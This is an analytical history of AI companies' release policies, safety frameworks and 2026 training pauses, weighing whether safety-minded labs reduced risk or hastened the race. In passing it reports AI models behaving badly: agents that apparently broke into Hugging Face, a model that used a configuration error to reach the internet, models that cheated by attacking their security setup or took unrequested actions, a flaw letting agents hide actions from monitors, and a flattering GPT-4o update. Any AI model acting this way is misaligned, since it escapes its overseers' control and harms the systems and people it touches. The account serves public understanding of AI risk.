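OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3. In June 2020 it began selling access over the internet, saying that the income would pay for research, that few people had the hardware to run such a large model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it.

In March 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and hardware, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. He expected safety to become a stronger reason for secrecy, but said it was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". This is unusually direct evidence that competition was the main reason, because a company trying to disguise a commercial decision as caution would have said that safety mattered more.

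Musk's 2024 lawsuit described OpenAI as a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). In reply, OpenAI (2024) published the emails of January 2016 and argued that Musk had always understood that its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. His "Yup" in those emails makes it hard for him to claim that the secrecy surprised him. However, it does not show that OpenAI became secretive for safety reasons, since Sutskever had justified secrecy near AGI and hardly anyone thought that GPT-3 was close to it.

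Fear seems to have limited what OpenAI would publish, while competition influenced its choices within that limit. In August 2025, after free Chinese models had become popular, the company published the weights of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2. Its researchers had first trained a version to be as harmful as they could make it, and judged that it still fell short of the company's own danger threshold. DeepMind's secrecy also had a commercial side. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months to protect Google's competitive position.

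### Iterative deployment

A company can change or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI's main release strategy, iterative deployment, depends on keeping that control. The strategy is to release a series of gradually more capable models and use what goes wrong with each to make the next one safer.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI defended the strategy by arguing that small steps give people and governments time to adapt, and that laboratory tests cannot reveal everything that millions of users will do with a model. A company that worked in secret for years would also shock the world more when it released something. The strategy worked in April 2025, when users noticed that a GPT-4o update had made the model too flattering and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

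Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to the company's *Core Views*, it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, which makes this one of the largest sacrifices any of these companies is known to have made for the sake of restraint. But the decision delayed the race only until a rival released its own chatbot.

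The main objection to iterative deployment is that it assumes people will survive every mistake. An opinion article in Down To Earth compares the approach to getting as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like. Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. After 20 releases, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. Learning from small errors could reduce the chance with each release, but only if the small errors resemble the large one. A system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction would produce no small errors to learn from.

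In 2023, OpenAI accepted that the balance of benefits and dangers might shift, and said it would significantly change its plans if that happened. Releasing models to the public gradually could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test.

Safe Superintelligence originally planned to release nothing before it had a safe superintelligence. The plan would protect the company from pressure to sell products, but would also prevent it from learning from users. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now considered gradual release more important than he had before, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it.

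### The Charter's promise to help a rival

Deciding what to release does not settle whether to keep building. In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that addressed its founders' fear of a race. If another project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise had several conditions:

- The other project had to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".
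- It had to be close to AGI before OpenAI was. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".
- The two organisations would work out the details in an agreement for each case.

On paper, no other promise by these companies is as demanding, because OpenAI would have to give up winning the race. Keeping the promise would also make the race safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take fewer risks when they mind less if a rival wins.

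However, OpenAI would judge whether the conditions applied. Suppose it thought Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would have to help if it trusted Anthropic and rated its own chances lower. If it also gave itself a 60% chance, or decided that Anthropic's values were wrong, it could keep competing. Founders who started companies because they distrusted their rivals are unlikely to trust them when the clause would apply. There is no public sign that OpenAI has invoked it.

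### Three safety frameworks

From 2023 the companies made more detailed promises about their own models. Each company set levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, at which it would add safeguards or stop.

| Framework | First version | Thresholds | Action required | Allowance for competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Abilities that call for a higher AI Safety Level (ASL) | Until 2026: add the safeguards for that level, or pause | In an emergency; from 2024, if a rival was about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
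| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | "High" and "Critical" | High: add safeguards before release. Critical: also add them during development | Since 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | "Critical Capability Levels" | Make a response plan, which may put development or release on hold | Since 2025, Google's adherence may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

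All three companies therefore left themselves a way out if their competitors were less careful. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union then drew on the frameworks in their rules for frontier AI.

Anthropic's policy changed what the company built. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with modest scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous questions and answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. But Anthropic wrote the policy itself and could relax it, and eight days before the launch it narrowed the security standard, which no longer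 required protection against sophisticated insiders.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped an earlier promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the danger at an acceptable level. Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to a TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member preferred flexible responses over tying the company "to the mast".

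Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the main reason. If one careful company paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were harder to recognise than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long trial with people working in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies ended. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest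 safeguards. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had called its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund summarise another reason, given by Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to pause or spend heavily.

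Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead with a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained the danger, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own precautions are worse.

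If Anthropic built such a model and OpenAI was two months behind with weak safeguards, neither promise would apply. OpenAI's Charter clause applies when a trustworthy rival is ahead, while Anthropic's policy mainly covers cases where its rival is far behind. Neither promise restrains two evenly matched companies that distrust each other, which is the situation their founders had most reason to fear.

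Williams and Freund were at first mostly critical of the change, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have warned governments more convincingly than a published report in which Anthropic admitted to grave danger and defended going ahead. They worried that other companies would copy the retreat. Anthropic also chooses its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It requires an outside review only when a report covers a model as capable as the one described above and omits important information.

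They later became more positive, because the old promise had always given Anthropic a way out and they had doubted that it would really pause. They preferred an honest account of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic also agreed to publish a report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including the riskiest ones it uses only internally, and to explain why the models' benefits justify those dangers.

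The case for honesty is strong, but the earlier promise had some value even with its escape clause. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to announce that it was lowering its standards because of a named or obvious competitor, and defend that decision in public. Under version 3.0, it can proceed without breaking its word. Many people had also believed the pledge was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so they have some reason to doubt the new promises.

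### How Astra passed a threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provides a detailed example of a threshold in use:

1. **The definition.** A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a broad goal.
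2. **The suspicion.** On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might qualify. It began to monitor every use of Astra with tools.
3. **The tests.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protective barrier and, separately, turned an ordinary user account into full control of an operating system.
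4. **The finding.** On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.
5. **The required action.** OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking unauthorised actions, both during development and before release.
6. **The release.** OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but kept its most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers.

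Astra's safeguards were an improvement, but OpenAI's own figures show why it needed several layers of them. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and stricter rules for suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate work.

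To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security system. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This result is reassuring about this kind of cheating, but not about Astra's conduct in general, because Astra made unrequested attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. OpenAI also relies on monitoring Astra's written reasoning, which had become harder to monitor.

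Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as stopping. Its 2025 framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the suspicion arose, said that much of the company's work with Astra remained paused, while some training and testing continued under its strictest security rules. OpenAI wrote those rules and decided when it had met them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also planning to change the framework, though it told reporters that this was more than a reaction to Hugging Face.

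OpenAI loosened the limits on access within about two months, at least for professionals. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers, and planned to extend it to all approved members of a security programme in the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes. As with GPT-2, OpenAI used the delay to give defenders a head start, but this time it had much better evidence of danger.

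### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training more in response to accidents than to thresholds. Immediately after the July attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs continued. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

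OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This expense continues after a pause ends and may eventually exceed the cost of the pause.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found several unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October with no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet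 curbs* (2026), so the pause lasted eleven days at most. OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure.

Outsiders could only partly judge whether OpenAI was ready to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards. In late October the two organisations said they had not verified the repairs.

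OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, about seven weeks after the news broke, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed it among the models the company was holding back. OpenAI lost whatever the new model would have earned, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

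This decision fits the belief that AI could end human control better than any other OpenAI made in 2026, because the reported fault was that the model exceeded its authority. But it also made ordinary business sense, since few customers want an agent that ignores its limits, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits and new laws.

OpenAI has not publicly credited any one person with these decisions. It says that its Safety Advisory Group may review such judgements and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. There is no public evidence that the committee had to use its power to hold back a model.

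Anthropic also slowed down, although it had dropped its general promise to pause. By the end of November it had decided to delay the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. The cost of the delay and the names of the people who decided on it are not public. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the delay is better evidence of foresight than a pause forced by an accident would be. But six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two of research that Amodei had in mind.

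The pauses are also some evidence against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument for version 3.0, because OpenAI stopped important work twice in one summer and autumn and remained a leading company. A year-long pause might still have the effect Anthropic fears, but none of these companies has tried one.

On 30 November OpenAI complained, much as Anthropic had in February, that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control of its own future, and called on every frontier company to make the same commitment. InfoCom noted that OpenAI had not settled how anyone would enforce the limits it proposed or what role governments might play. OpenAI had also calculated its published measurements of progress with internal code,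 so outsiders could not check them.

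## Whether the safety-minded companies reduced the danger or sped up the race

When Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, he thought a careful AI company could leave the world safer than it would have been without one. He wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's record supported this strategy, though he admitted to many mistakes. Some critics think instead that companies founded out of fear of AI have mostly brought the danger closer. Both claims are about the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the companies not existed.

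### The counterfactual question

Compared with a world in which nobody had founded DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, did powerful AI come sooner, and was it safer when it came? The answer to both questions could be yes, so a judgement has to weigh speed against safety. The companies did harm on balance if

*years by which they hastened AI × risk that each extra year would have removed > risk that their safety work removed*

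Suppose, hypothetically, that the safety-minded companies brought AGI forward by three years, that each of those years would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that the companies' safety work lowered it by 4 points. Overall, they would have raised the risk by 2 points. If they had brought AGI forward by only one year, they would have lowered the risk by 2 points.

An extra year of preparation is more useful at some stages of AI development than at others. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to be worth studying for the worst dangers. If he is right, it hardly matters that the companies made each stage arrive sooner, as long as the time between the first models worth studying and the first that could escape control did not get shorter. A shorter period would matter a great deal, and OpenAI and Anthropic could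 be shortening it by using their models to help build the next ones. Governments also need time, and a legislature may take just as long to regulate a strong model as a weak one.

The answer also depends on which companies are missing from the imagined world. If only Anthropic were missing, OpenAI would still be there. Even if all four were missing, their founders would still have been interested in AI. Amodei, for example, worked at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI, and he might have spent the decade improving Google's models.

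Nobody can measure these companies' effect directly, because we can't observe a history without them and the outcome is still unknown. Indirect evidence can show whether a rival was about to do the same thing, whether one company acted because of another, and whether a trend changed when a company arrived. This evidence is better for judging speed than safety, because a prevented disaster leaves no record, while product launches have dates and competitors react to them in public.

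### DeepMind and the companies that followed it

DeepMind's clearest effect on the race was to frighten Musk and Altman into starting OpenAI. They might have done so anyway, since Altman's 2015 email named Google, which would have been a rich and capable competitor even without DeepMind. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all modern language models depend on.

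DeepMind may also have sped up China's work on AI. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and the next year it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. The Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. But Chinese companies were already interested in AI before AlphaGo, and Baidu had opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley by 2014.

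*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that the compute used to train notable AI systems began doubling about every six months in the early 2010s, before OpenAI existed. It also found that in late 2015 some companies began training systems with 10 to 100 times more compute than usual, and that AlphaGo was among the first of these systems. The safety-minded companies were among those that exceeded the general trend the most, though they did not start it.

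### ChatGPT

The best evidence that these companies sped up the race comes from what followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Until then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Anthropic had such a product but was holding it back. This restraint did not slow OpenAI, because Anthropic could have released its chatbot at any time.

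An estimated 100 million people used ChatGPT within two months of its release. The New York Times reported that December that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google merged its two AI laboratories in April. Around that time, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Mallaby concludes that the incentives for gradual progress crumbled once ChatGPT became popular.

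Somebody else would probably have released a popular chatbot before long. Two researchers who had left Google, frustrated that it was reluctant to release their chatbot, launched Character.AI in September 2022. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, two weeks before ChatGPT, and withdrew it after three days because it invented facts. These cases suggest that ChatGPT brought the commercial race forward by a year or two at most, though that is a guess. That is still about as much time as Amodei now hopes to gain by slowing down.

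OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the safest course might be to develop AGI soon but gradually. If people waited while chips accumulated, whoever finally started could use them all at once, and AI ability would jump. But OpenAI weakened this defence by encouraging the production of more chips. ChatGPT created much of the demand for new ones, and in early 2024 Altman was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars to build more chip factories.

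### Anthropic at the frontier

Anthropic's public statements were narrower than the promise not to push the frontier that critics often accuse it of breaking. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) said the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it would be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. Neither statement ruled out building or selling the best model in the world.

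Some people had reportedly heard a stronger assurance in private. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed that the model beat GPT-4 on many tests, an account circulated on LessWrong that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The account is second-hand, and the two men may have understood their conversation differently.

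Anthropic told other investors nearly the opposite. In April 2023 TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* described a fundraising document in which the company planned a model ten times more capable than the best then available. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". By early 2025 Anthropic was rushing to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet while closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. It raised $81.3 billion in a share sale in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). By comparison, Musk thought in 2015 that a commitment of $1 billion would make OpenAI look serious.

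Without Anthropic, investors would probably have given some of the money it raised to OpenAI or Google, but Anthropic also gave both companies another competitor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and a former DeepMind researcher co-founded the French developer Mistral. xAI raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT appeared. The fund's managers wanted the chips partly for trading and showed no sign of fearing that AI could cause human extinction.

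### Safety practices that spread

Safety frameworks are the strongest evidence that the safety-minded companies reduced the danger. Eleven companies adopted one after Anthropic did, and lawmakers in America and Europe borrowed from them. But Anthropic was not the only cause. The organisation now called METR had helped to develop the idea, and in autumn 2023 the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Governments might have asked for something similar anyway, but without a working example from one company they would have found it harder to tell the others exactly what they wanted. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and its example may now encourage other companies to weaken their commitments.

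Safety research has also grown. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time, up from 400 in 2022. The companies employ and train many of them. But ChatGPT's success made many people worry about AI for the first time, so some of the growth was a response to the speed-up these companies had caused. Without the companies, the field would have been smaller but might have had more time to do its work.

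The companies' record of disclosing accidents is mixed. Hugging Face had announced the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI had little chance to keep the incident quiet. It did let METR and Redwood Research investigate, though it could have refused. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A less worried developer might have said nothing, although a California law already required large developers to report some serious incidents to the state. The public learned about real dangers from these disclosures, but the companies' own systems had caused the harm.

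In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, and presumably would have done so without the three laboratory heads, whose signatures made the statement harder to dismiss. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, listened to the three largely because they had built the systems that alarmed people. He met them the week before the statement appeared and announced the Bletchley summit the week after.

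### Laws and lobbying

Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, three weeks before California's governor signed it. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had already tried to pass a stricter bill, SB 1047, so he would have tried again without Anthropic's support. But an endorsement from a leading developer made it harder for the others to claim that no company could operate under such rules.

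Anthropic had been less helpful over SB 1047, asking legislators in July 2024 to remove the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs but did not fully endorse it. Musk publicly supported the bill, one of the few signs that he would accept limits on his own company. OpenAI opposed it. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation around the world.

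By 2026, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Anthropic were funding opposing political campaigns, although both companies were founded on the same fear. Brockman was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes separate AI laws in each state. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides would have had less money if neither company had been founded. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further.

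### "Pacing the Frontier"

The events of July to December 2026 tested whether leading companies can steer the rest of the industry. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Signatures had risen from 1,134 to about 1,337 by the time Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about the letter in his newsletter. Clark and Amodei had both signed it, as had OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of Safe Superintelligence.

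Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted a way to slow down if it became necessary, but were not yet asking anyone to do so. They also said that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, yet all would prefer that everybody stopped.

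Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' open letter and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. OpenAI's involvement made the letter less of a staff revolt and more of a joint position. Mowshowitz wants much stricter limits, but in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* he called it the most important open letter in years and said it had raised his hopes that humanity would survive.

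Days earlier, however, many of the same companies had signed another public letter supporting open models. No government could slow the use of such models once people had downloaded them. Anthropic did not sign that letter, but the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the company said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

### The replies to Amodei

Amodei went further in his September essay, saying that companies must slow down now. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, but Altman promised only evaluators, not a limit on OpenAI's progress, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" without proposing a policy. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns,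 according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

President Trump opposed a slowdown, but on 29 September he presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists four layers of control:

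- Each company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai, whose firm sells such audits and so has a financial interest, complained of a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors.

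The accord includes a version of Amodei's first step, outside evaluation, but no limit on the pace of development. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House made some progress on Amodei's third step, cooperation with China, by agreeing in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

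### What had followed by December

Officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company was to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each was also to aim for its board committee to meet by the January date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies finish writing their own standards.

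On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to give the government power to temporarily halt the development of dangerous models. He also wanted a law to stop companies, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version that exempted safety work. Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman admitting that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

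The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 90 days and needs each one to build the next. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and reduce output from 4 models a year to about 3.5. A 90-day wait would halve output. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. There was no public sign that any rival had copied Anthropic's six-week delay or its 14-day rule. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also gave his rivals a reason to use those weeks to catch up.

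Leading companies could therefore get others to accept inspection, at least on paper, but had not got them to slow down. Even the inspection was not entirely their doing, since the Hugging Face attack had led OpenAI to commission outside investigators before Amodei's September essay. Three days is also far too short to judge the November proposals. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely. Such a law could force every company to accept a delay that none would copy voluntarily. If Congress passes one along Amodei's lines, Anthropic will deserve some of the credit, but the election and the Hugging Face attack will also have contributed.

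### How the participants judge the result

Shane Legg has been the most hesitant. In an October 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for AI's abilities. Legg said it was hard to judge because nobody knew what would have happened without DeepMind. He recalled that in the early days hardly anyone would take a job in AGI safety, and that the first person he hired for it agreed to work only part-time, for fear of damaging his career. Legg's account supports the view that DeepMind made the subject respectable, but that respectability also drew people into building AGI.

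Hassabis regrets how things went more than his own part in them. He told The Guardian in August 2025 that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and used AI for more projects like AlphaFold. He assumes that DeepMind could have kept AI in the laboratory if OpenAI had not interfered. But Google's investors might not have agreed, and DeepMind itself had shown the world with AlphaGo what a laboratory like it could do.

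Amodei's verdict on Anthropic assumes that rivals would have advanced almost as fast without it and that they copy precautions they would otherwise have skipped. There is better evidence that they copy frameworks and the use of evaluators than that they copy anything that slows a company down. Outsiders can only partly check his claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His argument also assumes that Anthropic's staff want people to stay in charge. Lotz cites a report by her colleague Madison Mills that some employees expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected that idea and disputed the report.

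Eliezer Yudkowsky reached the opposite verdict. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk did could make up for how badly the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In his view, it destroyed a spirit of cooperation among researchers and turned the question of safety into a question of who would own the AI. He and Nate Soares think a developer's care makes almost no difference, so they see enormous harm in hastening superintelligence and almost no offsetting benefit. If alignment is easier than they think, safety research counts for much more. Their verdict on OpenAI also depends on the assumption that the early cooperation would have lasted, and Google's and Facebook's bidding for DeepMind in 2014 suggests that it was already fragile.

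People who doubt the danger judge the companies by a different standard. If Yann LeCun is right that the risk of catastrophe is effectively zero, faster progress did not raise it, and the companies' mistake was to frighten people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because one failure could then affect everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar objection to Amodei's proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never discussed aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also argued that a law aimed only at frontier laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Established companies often do benefit from regulation they help to write.
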